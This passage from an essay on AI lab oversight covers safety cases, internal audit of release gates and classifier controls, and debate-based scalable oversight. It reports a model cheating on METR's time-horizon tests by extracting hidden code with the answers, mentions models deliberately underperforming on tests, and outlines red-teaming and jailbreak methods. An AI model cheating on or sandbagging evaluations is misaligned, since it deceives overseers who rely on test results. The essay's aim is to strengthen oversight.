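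Developers who answer such questions can no longer hide a bad result by leaving it out. They would have to lie, which is riskier, especially if a named employee signs the answers and internal reviewers can later compare them with the logs. But the questions have to be worded precisely. The developers of the model that scored 52% might honestly believe that a technique worth 18 points was not a "drastic" improvement, so their reviewers should ask for every technique that added more than, say, two points.

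Full disclosure can also leave a result unclear. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, again with answers to a questionnaire, and tried to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. A reviewer who knew everything METR knew about these runs could still need expert judgment to interpret them.

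### What the argument leaves out

The main objection to safety cases is that reviewers end up checking the developers' argument without asking what is missing from it. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published its findings in *The Nimrod Review*.

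Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. According to Parallel Project Training's summary of the review, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An independent adviser did not prevent this. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety", with obscure language, audits that covered only process, and too little involvement from the people who operated the aircraft.

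Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases more generally. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one problem she identifies is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and reviewers who start from their argument may do the same. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

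Financial auditors face a similar temptation when a company owns an asset that nobody trades and its managers have to estimate the value. An auditor can check the managers' calculation, or make a separate estimate and compare the two. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why audits of complex estimates kept going wrong. The study's title, *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, describes something close to what critics fear reviewers will do with a safety case. Given how experienced these auditors were, inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

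Supporters of safety cases reject some of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argued in 2020 that companies don't always write safety cases at the end of development, though they took confirmation bias seriously. In industries such as aviation, engineers are supposed to start the case early and let it influence the design. But Habli and two other colleagues now find that AI safety cases mostly do come at the end. According to Feakins and colleagues, AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft makers can point to design decisions that made an accident less likely.

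Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would rather have developers compile the evidence of danger in a risk report. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt predicts that an emphasis on safety cases will mostly produce bad ones and make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. Developers could still include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it. A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that the name "risk report" would make developers more willing to write about extreme dangers. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his inquiry's 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues list the ministry among the authorities that have since rejected risk cases.

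### Counter-cases and other replies

A more promising reply is to have reviewers write their own case. The team that examined DeepMind's safety case followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. It made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developers have not justified their conclusion. In one, the team argued that DeepMind had relied only on tests of the model and had given no evidence about how the company developed and managed it. The team could not have found this fault by checking DeepMind's claims one at a time, because none of them covered development or management.

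Even this team failed to follow up on some omissions it had noticed. At the end of the project, it reread the doubts its members had written down on first reading and found a few significant ones it had never developed. One was that a model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively. The team blamed a lack of time, but a detailed method may also have focused its attention on the claims DeepMind had made rather than on what they left out. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down their own worries before they read the developers' case, and checking at the end that somebody has answered each one.

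Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose making the opposition between developers and challengers permanent, as in a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution partly cancel out. The developers argue as strongly as they can that the system is safe. Internal challengers who had no part in writing the case then look for faults, followed by outsiders. This process also resembles debate, in which two experts argue before a judge who knows less. But the proposal calls for internal challengers who are subject-matter experts, so the company would again need people who are hard to find.

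In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) found that a more deliberative mindset, meant to help auditors think broadly and use information from a variety of sources, made them better at identifying unreasonable estimates. The experiment concerned accounting, so it is only indirect evidence about AI reviewers, but it suggests that part of the problem is how people approach a review and that a company could change this fairly cheaply.

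These replies help little if the people who approve a release do not understand the case. Offshore oil and gas operators now produce safety cases of 400 to 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers these documents are meant to protect will ever read one. This problem could be worse at AI laboratories, where staff can use AI to generate a coherent safety case that nobody in the company fully understands.

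For this reason, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding. They would have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For instance, before approving the model that scored 52%, an executive who did not know whether better elicitation would have added 18 points would have to say so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also propose tests of this understanding, but have not yet tried them on anyone who makes such decisions.

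## The view that reviewers should audit the organisation, not the model

An executive can fully understand a safety case and still approve something dangerous if somebody has switched off a safeguard the case relies on. Discovering this takes access and persistence, but not much knowledge of machine learning. Some people therefore want internal reviewers to audit the organisation. Specialists would still judge what a model can do, while the reviewers would check whether the company's safety controls exist and run, and whether staff follow them.

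Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the fullest case for this view. The people who evaluate a model during training are often its developers, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without realising it. An auditor could sit in on their discussions and question convenient interpretations, or examine how the company decides which abilities to test. Schuett also worries that staff may comply only superficially with safety frameworks in which AI laboratories promise to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, because a pause would cost so much. An auditor could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents.

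Auditors would also give the board information that doesn't depend on the executives. A chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company faces, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells it how far to trust that estimate. An engineer who thought a model was unsafe could go to the auditors without taking secrets outside the company.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. But this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and none of these studies concerns AI laboratories.

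### Three levels of audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), an earlier proposal, kept auditors much closer to the product. It set out a framework for auditing a single AI system inside the company before its release. The auditors define the audit's scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system, and then reflect on whether its risks are acceptable and how to reduce them. An auditor with little technical skill can notice that a document is missing, but testing the system takes a good deal more.

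Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, separate the work by level, and estimate how much each level costs, how much it disrupts releases and how quickly its findings go out of date:

| Level | What auditors check | Findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
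| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | Less quickly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions, with the right information, and follow the company's rules | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are plausible. Findings about a model go out of date quickly because developers change it and users invent new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and auditors have long experience of checking them in other industries. A model-level audit needs scarce specialists and may force developers to rerun tests just before a release, while a governance audit consists mostly of interviews and reading.

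The expertise gap therefore matters least at the system and governance levels, where this view is strongest. But auditors who work only at these levels cannot answer some important questions. For instance, they can find out whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining all three levels, though this requires the most resources. Their illustrative plan includes three audits that would together take 280 days, too long for one auditor to finish in a working year: 100 days for the tests for cyberattack abilities, 100 for the safety classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers) and 80 for incident response.

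### An audit of a release gate

Suppose a laboratory has a release gate, a rule that nobody may release a model until certain checks are complete. The auditor starts by reading the written rule. It might require developers to test the version they will release, a safety committee to approve the results before release, and the chief executive to sign any exception. If the rule only requires "adequate" testing, the auditor cannot tell whether anyone has broken it and should report that as a fault.

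The auditor should then get a list of releases from the deployment system, because a release that bypassed the safety committee would not appear in the committee's records. Suppose the laboratory made 60 releases in a year, counting minor updates, and six skipped a required test. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of the six about 92% of the time. If only one release had skipped the test, the sample would miss it two times out of three, so the auditor should also check every major release.

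For each release in the sample, the auditor looks in the logs for the dates when the tests finished, the committee approved the results and customers gained access, and checks that the version numbers match. For the model that scored 52% on the biological weapons test, the auditor might find that the committee approved the results two days after the release. Anyone who can read a log could establish this, whether or not 52% was a fair measure of the model's ability.

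Reviewers next examine the exceptions. The laboratory may have had good reasons to waive a test, but someone with the authority to waive it should have signed the waiver, explained it and set an expiry date. If the chief executive waived a test for a third of all releases, the board should probably be told, even if every waiver met these requirements.

The report to the board would rate how serious the late approval was, explain what could go wrong and recommend a remedy, such as software that blocks a release until approval is recorded. In the format Gomez and colleagues suggest, it would also include management's reply, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. The auditor later asks for evidence that this person has fixed the problem.

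An audit of the organisation would not reveal weak elicitation. If the developers never tried best-of-N sampling, the committee could still have approved the result on time, with every record in order. The auditor can check whether the company had someone independent repeat the elicitation, but then has to rely on that person's skill.

### Sourcing, frequency and access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors know how people there really work and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and has more experience of auditing, but it knows less about the technology and the company must share more secrets with it. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house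 by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists as needed and can keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company.

Auditors in other industries typically check high-risk areas once a year. That may be enough for a board's decision-making procedures, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits. They suggest more frequent audits of the riskiest areas, rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an unexpected problem, and continuous automated checks. But each extra audit takes developers and safety staff away from their work, and somebody has to make sure the automated checks are working.

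The auditors' access determines what they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends, and written procedures show how it plans to do it. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow the procedures, and technical records such as logs and test results to learn whether the software does what its designers intended. If the company withholds the technical records, the auditors can give only limited assurance about technical controls and should tell the board about this limit.

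### The classifier that did not run

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed the kind of failure such an audit might catch. Its written safeguards plan calls for classifiers that block dangerous uses of its models in real time, though it exempts some users. But the classifiers meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's risk report. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

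The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything that people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. However, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that the incident was not minor,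 whatever the outcome, because the gap also disabled its own logging.

An ordinary control test would very probably have found the problem. An auditor would have listed every way people can access the models, then sent a harmless prompt designed to trigger the classifier through each one. On the contractors' platforms the model would have answered, and the auditor could have seen that the classifier was off without knowing how it worked.

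The records should also have made auditors suspicious. Given how many transcripts the later review flagged, a working classifier would presumably have flagged hundreds, so an auditor who saw no flags from platforms used for red-teaming should have asked why. But an auditor who examined only a sample of flagged traffic would have noticed nothing, because the contractors' traffic never entered that record. Even a random sample of all traffic might have missed it. If contractors had produced 0.2% of all exchanges, a sample of 100 would have contained none of theirs about 82% of the time. Auditors therefore need to sample each route separately.

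Listing the routes might have been the hardest part. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, so an auditor who relied on that report would have left them out too. An auditor who checked the vendors' contracts and invoices would have found them. Paying for the work of 50,000 people would almost certainly leave records in a company's accounts, and auditors are trained to trace such records.

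The more often the company ran the test, the sooner the auditor would have found the gap. If the contractors worked at a steady pace, they produced about 12 million exchanges a month. A quarterly test would have revealed the problem after at most 36 million exchanges, and an automated daily test after about 400,000.

It is unclear how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted the company that contractors on the same platforms had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, but The Next Web treats this as a separate incident. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and believes that similar faults are now more likely to exist. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that such faults are the right thing to worry about. In the same report Anthropic disclosed that a filter on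 its training data had failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed. An audit team could look for more such faults by finding every use of the "internal use" setting and asking who approved it.

### The EU Code and the developers

European rules now give developers a reason to set up this kind of audit. Many leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Code requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how well the company identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose whether to use internal auditors, outsiders or both.

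Few developers seem to have gone much further. According to Schuett, none of the leading ones appeared to have an internal audit function by 2024, though this was based on public information and some may have had one under another name. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about these companies' governance as a whole, as opposed to particular models or security controls. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company and so would normally have internal auditors, but they may not examine DeepMind's safety framework.

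Anthropic has a compliance team and has obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification is a useful outside check on its management system, but it doesn't replace auditors who report to the board throughout the year and can test any control they choose.

### Paperwork and danger

Executives may resist giving auditors that much freedom. Schuett warns that audits can delay releases by weeks or months, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Auditors who depend on the executives' goodwill may choose to audit controls they expect to pass.

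Michael Power, an accounting scholar, raised a deeper objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can check, so the paperwork improves but doesn't cover the danger. Schuett acknowledges Power's related concern that being seen to have an audit may do more for an organisation's legitimacy than anything the auditors find. Yet Schuett also tells developers that the first to adopt internal audit would probably get most of the publicity, a motive Power would distrust.

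The 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, supports Power's argument. Investigators found that Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had not patched. Gomez and colleagues cite the breach as a warning against auditing only governance.

Supporters of internal audit can reply that Equifax needed auditors who tested its computers as well as its policies. The same applies to Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report listed real-time classifiers among its protections while the contractors' platforms were running without them. An auditor would have found the fault in minutes by sending a test prompt through those platforms, but not by checking only the documents.

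This is a good answer when a company already has a control to test, but it is less convincing when nobody has realised that a control is needed. If a company has never considered that a model might deliberately underperform on its tests, auditors who work from the company's list of risks will find nothing wrong. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors map the steps that could lead to each harm and look for points where something should stop it, which may reveal missing controls. But to map those steps properly, an auditor has to know roughly what the model can do, and will usually have to ask the developers or someone with similar skills.

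## The view that a good procedure lets weaker reviewers judge stronger experts

An auditor who asks the developers what a model can do must decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, think a weaker judge can often do this with the right procedure. Such a procedure usually gives someone with the relevant knowledge a reason to expose mistakes. In most of these researchers' work the experts are AI systems, but much of the reasoning also applies to human developers.

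### One counterexample is enough

Red teams already benefit from the simplest version of this idea. If developers claim that a model will never explain how to make a nerve agent, one transcript of it doing so refutes the claim. A red-teamer picks a request the model should refuse, tries many ways of asking, builds on whichever attempt comes closest to working, and saves the transcript so the developers can reproduce the failure. The red-teamer doesn't need to know how the developers trained the model or why the attack worked. Someone has to judge whether the answer is dangerous, but a chemist can do that without knowing any machine learning.

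A red team that finds no failures has learned much less. Suppose it runs 1,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the ways customers will use the model, and sees no failures. The team can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails in less than about 0.3% of uses, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Over 100 million similar uses, that could still mean up to about 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the team would need about three million tests without a failure.

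Even these figures are optimistic, because attackers do not behave like a random sample of customers. They keep trying until something works, then repeat it or share it. A thousand unsuccessful attacks show mainly that this red team could not break the model in the time it had, so the result depends on the team's skill. Developers also rarely claim that a model never fails. If they claim only that failures are rare, one bad transcript does not refute that claim, and reviewers still have to weigh arguments.

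### How a debate narrows a dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, but neither system has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues thought researchers would have to test in each setting.

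"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or prices, but each system picks the point it expects to be decisive. If both are skilled, the line of argument they follow is therefore evidence about all the ones they left out.

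For example, suppose a debater claims that there are 78,600 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them but can add. The debater has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and since the two figures must add up to 78,600, at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false one, the debater splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and so on. After 20 halvings, a single number is left, so the judge can settle a claim about a million numbers by doing 20 additions and checking whether that one number is prime.

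Irving and colleagues generalised this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in a class called P. If an expert can offer a solution for it to check, it can settle those in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

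With a second expert who can reply, the judge can settle any question of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x is the first expert's statement, y is the reply, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula is true if the first expert can make some statement that wins the judge's verdict whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of this kind.

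Deciding which player should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns is a problem in PSPACE. A novice could not work out the answer, but could learn it by watching two perfect players play one game and counting the score. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge of a debate need not read the whole transcript. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly fixed amount of reading.

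The theorem assumes optimal play, in which both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement. It also assumes a judge who applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says only that it is "tempting" to conclude that a person could supervise models on all such problems. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also reject a premise that neither expert thinks to defend because both accept it. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding out which people judge well.

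### Consultancy, critique and weak-to-strong training

Most internal reviews are closer to what researchers call consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks questions. Experiments on debate often use consultancy as the baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these experiments were less accurate under consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A reviewer who reads the developers' report and sends them questions is in the judge's position, except that the developers usually believe what they are arguing.

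In critique, a second expert or model points out flaws in the answer. This helps when the judge can recognise a flaw but would not have found it alone. If the criticism is wrong or too technical to judge, then someone has to criticise it in turn, and if this continues long enough it becomes a debate.

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn the rule the supervisor was trying to apply, without copying the supervisor's mistakes. For instance, reviewers might label a few hundred of a model's answers as dangerous or harmless, then train a model on those labels to screen millions more. But if the reviewers cannot recognise their own mistakes, they will struggle to tell whether the model has copied those mistakes.

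### How a novice can choose between experts

Courts had to judge experts long before AI laboratories did. In the philosophical study *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, the agreement of other experts, and assessments of the experts' competence.

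A novice listening to two experts usually cannot tell whether their technical claims are true, but can see how each deals with the other's objections. If one has an answer to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though Goldman took this as a sign of greater expertise rather than conclusive proof. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because an expert can be coached to give them.

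Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears when they are not independent. Suppose an expert would approve 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. A novice who is initially 50% confident that a model is safe should be 75% confident after the expert approves it. A second approval from an equally reliable expert whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's raises this to 90%. But if the second expert just follows the first, the novice should stay at 75%, and ten more followers would make no difference. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle behind this and thinks Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Still, a reviewer who hears that five developers agree should at least find out whether more than one of them looked at the data.

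Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who could not follow the studies could still see who had paid for them.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. Few people can predict whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day next century, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right has earned some trust, even from people who don't understand the method. A company could apply this fairly easily by having developers and challengers each write down the score they expect before every test. After a dozen tests, a reviewer would know whose predictions were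 closer.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that approaches like Goldman's will reliably lead novices to a better-justified judgment. That doubt is reasonable for a juror who sees two experts once. Internal reviewers are better placed than most novices because they deal with the same developers for years and can insist on written predictions. But the developers' record of predicting test scores may reveal little about whether they are right about a danger that has never occurred.

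### Paying people to take sides

A company can also influence what its experts look for. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that an organisation that needs evidence on both sides of a decision may do better with two partisans than with one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate and extend this reasoning in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose a company can release a model with standard, stricter or lighter safeguards. It will choose stricter ones if it finds only evidence of danger, lighter ones if it finds only evidence of safety, and standard ones if it finds both or neither. The company cannot write a contract that pays for good evidence, because nobody could prove to a court how good the evidence was. But it can pay a bonus that depends on which safeguards it chooses.

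Suppose each search, for danger or for safety, has a 40% chance of finding something. A lone investigator who earns a bonus for changing the decision has a 40% chance of earning it by searching on one side. Searching on both sides doubles the work but raises the chance only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, because the findings cancel out if both searches succeed. An investigator who has already found something would do better to stop.

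Suppose two advocates each earn a bonus only if the decision moves in their favor. If both search, each wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and an advocate who does not search never wins. If a search costs $12,000 in effort, a $50,000 bonus is enough to make it worthwhile for each advocate. The lone investigator would need $150,000 to make the second search worthwhile.

If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and can only restore the standard safeguards, so the company has to pay for that outcome as well. Beniers and colleagues show that the company can pay less if the advocates work in turn, as when a spending ministry argues for its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Developers could argue for lighter safeguards first, and if they found evidence, the challengers would earn a bonus for keeping the standard ones. Working in turn takes longer, and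 the model also assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence, which is a strong assumption when one side keeps the logs.

### A debate over a release

A company could combine these ideas to decide about the model that scored 52% on the biological weapons test, when 70% would have signalled danger. The developers and an internal team of challengers would debate whether better elicitation could raise the score to 70%. The judge might be a chief risk officer who has never trained a model. Both teams would have the model, the logs and the same computing budget. They would write down their answers beforehand, so that neither could change its position when an argument went badly. In a small experiment with images, Irving and colleagues found that a rule like this made lying much harder.

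Suppose the test had 400 questions, and the model got 208 right and 192 wrong. It would need 280 right answers, or 72 more, to reach 70%. The challengers argue that best-of-N sampling would have raised the score to 70%. The developers reply that they tried it and it added little. The challengers then find in the log that the program choosing among the model's answers often picked a wrong one when a right one was available. The developers say that a better program would make no real difference.

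By this point the risk officer only needs to know whether a better program would correct at least 72 of the 192 wrong answers, or three in eight, assuming it spoils none of the right ones. The teams can draw 50 of the 192 at random, rerun them with the program the challengers prefer, and have a biologist mark the results. If it corrects five, the full score would be about 57% and the developers win; if it corrects 25, the score would be about 76% and the challengers win. If it corrects 18 or 19, the result is too close to three in eight to decide the dispute, and the teams have to rerun the rest.

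As with a safety case, the risk officer has to accept that one flaw can be enough to reject the developers' argument. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this unintuitive. A win for the developers is harder to interpret, because challengers who attack the wrong claim will lose even if the model is dangerous for a reason they missed. In theory, debaters always choose the best line of attack, but real teams won't always do so. The company should therefore let the challengers pursue several objections and record a verdict on each.

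The teams might also do better by cooperating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that experts who disagree should jointly reduce their dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. That would suit colleagues who have to work together afterwards, though it gives a timid challenger more chances to concede.

### Arguments too long for anyone to fault

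The risk officer could settle that dispute because the challengers knew where to look, but sometimes nobody does. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they had people debate physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

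Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Mathematicians can prove that a number has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The debate about counting primes had the same form, but there the opponent knew which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA-2048 argument to fool a judge, but they found the arguments in their physics debates much harder to distinguish from honest ones.

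The honest debater can say only that there is probably an error somewhere in the argument. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge has little basis for telling the two cases apart. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 20 at random will find the false step 2% of the time.

Such arguments are not hard to construct. The debater repeatedly chooses a plausible claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion were false. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is less than one in 1,000. The debater can then use the false claims to support the conclusion without knowing which ones are false. Developers could do something similar by accident. A reviewer might be right to distrust the conclusion of an 800-page safety case but be unable to find the page with the error.

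*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) offered a partial solution. Under its rules, an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful liar. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which loses much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

The next attempt was *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). One expert, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, but does not have to find the error. The prover picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They then repeat the process on that claim until they reach one the judge can check. At each stage, the judge also checks whether the estimates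 for the smaller claims are consistent with the estimate for the larger one. A prover who has hidden an error without knowing where it is can do little better than guess which estimate is wrong.

This protection may also cause an honest prover to lose with a correct argument. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37%, yet the prover may be unable to show that any single estimate is wrong enough to matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. But an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the estimates. The researchers later corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their definition of stability.

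An example from a more recent version, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), makes this condition easier to see. A researcher claims that most published papers on a subject support some assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the researcher counts 66 in favour. If the claim about the majority is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a challenger who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the researcher counts only 50 in favour, a single wrong one overturns the claim, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the challenger can win just by showing that the argument is too fragile. They also proved that no set of rules can do substantially better without assuming more about how the judge reaches a verdict.

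Developers who expected a debate like this would have a reason to support each important claim with several independent kinds of evidence, so that one mistake would not invalidate their case. But they may not have that much evidence. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain summary of the method, Elizabeth Barnes pointed out that the method does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. It avoids accepting obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest ones that look like them. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that nobody knows how often stable arguments exist in practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes an early attempt to train very small models this way, which did not produce truthful reasoning.

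Irving also acknowledged that the challenger has to know what the prover knows. Two copies of one AI model can meet this requirement because they can read each other's reasoning. In a company, the challengers are people who did not build the system and may not have seen the discarded results. Debate can therefore reduce how much the judge needs to know, but the challengers still need to know nearly as much as the developers. A company might manage with three or four such experts, whose arguments any number of less expert reviewers could judge, which is easier than making every reviewer an expert.

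### Two teams with one employer

The challengers also have to want to win. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) studied people with completely opposed interests who compete to persuade a decision-maker. Whatever helps one hurts the other, and in most such cases the competition reveals the whole truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that making persuaders' interests less aligned tends to increase what they reveal and cannot reduce it. Two teams inside one company are unlikely to have completely opposed interests, because both usually gain when the company does well.

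Suppose each challenger earns $10,000 for winning a debate but holds shares that would gain $50,000 from the release. A challenger who stops the release is $40,000 worse off. Without lying or making a deal with the developers, the challengers can argue hard about minor faults and neglect the one that would stop the release. A judge who knows less than either team may mistake the lively argument for a thorough one. Money may not be the main problem. If both teams believe that a more careless rival will release a similar model next month, neither will look hard for reasons to wait.

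Besides changing how it pays the challengers, the company could ask outsiders to choose some of the objections, so that the challengers cannot avoid the serious ones. But the chief risk officer who judges the debate also works for the company, and the chief executive may release the model even if the officer rules for the challengers.

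## The view that reviewers lack authority more than knowledge

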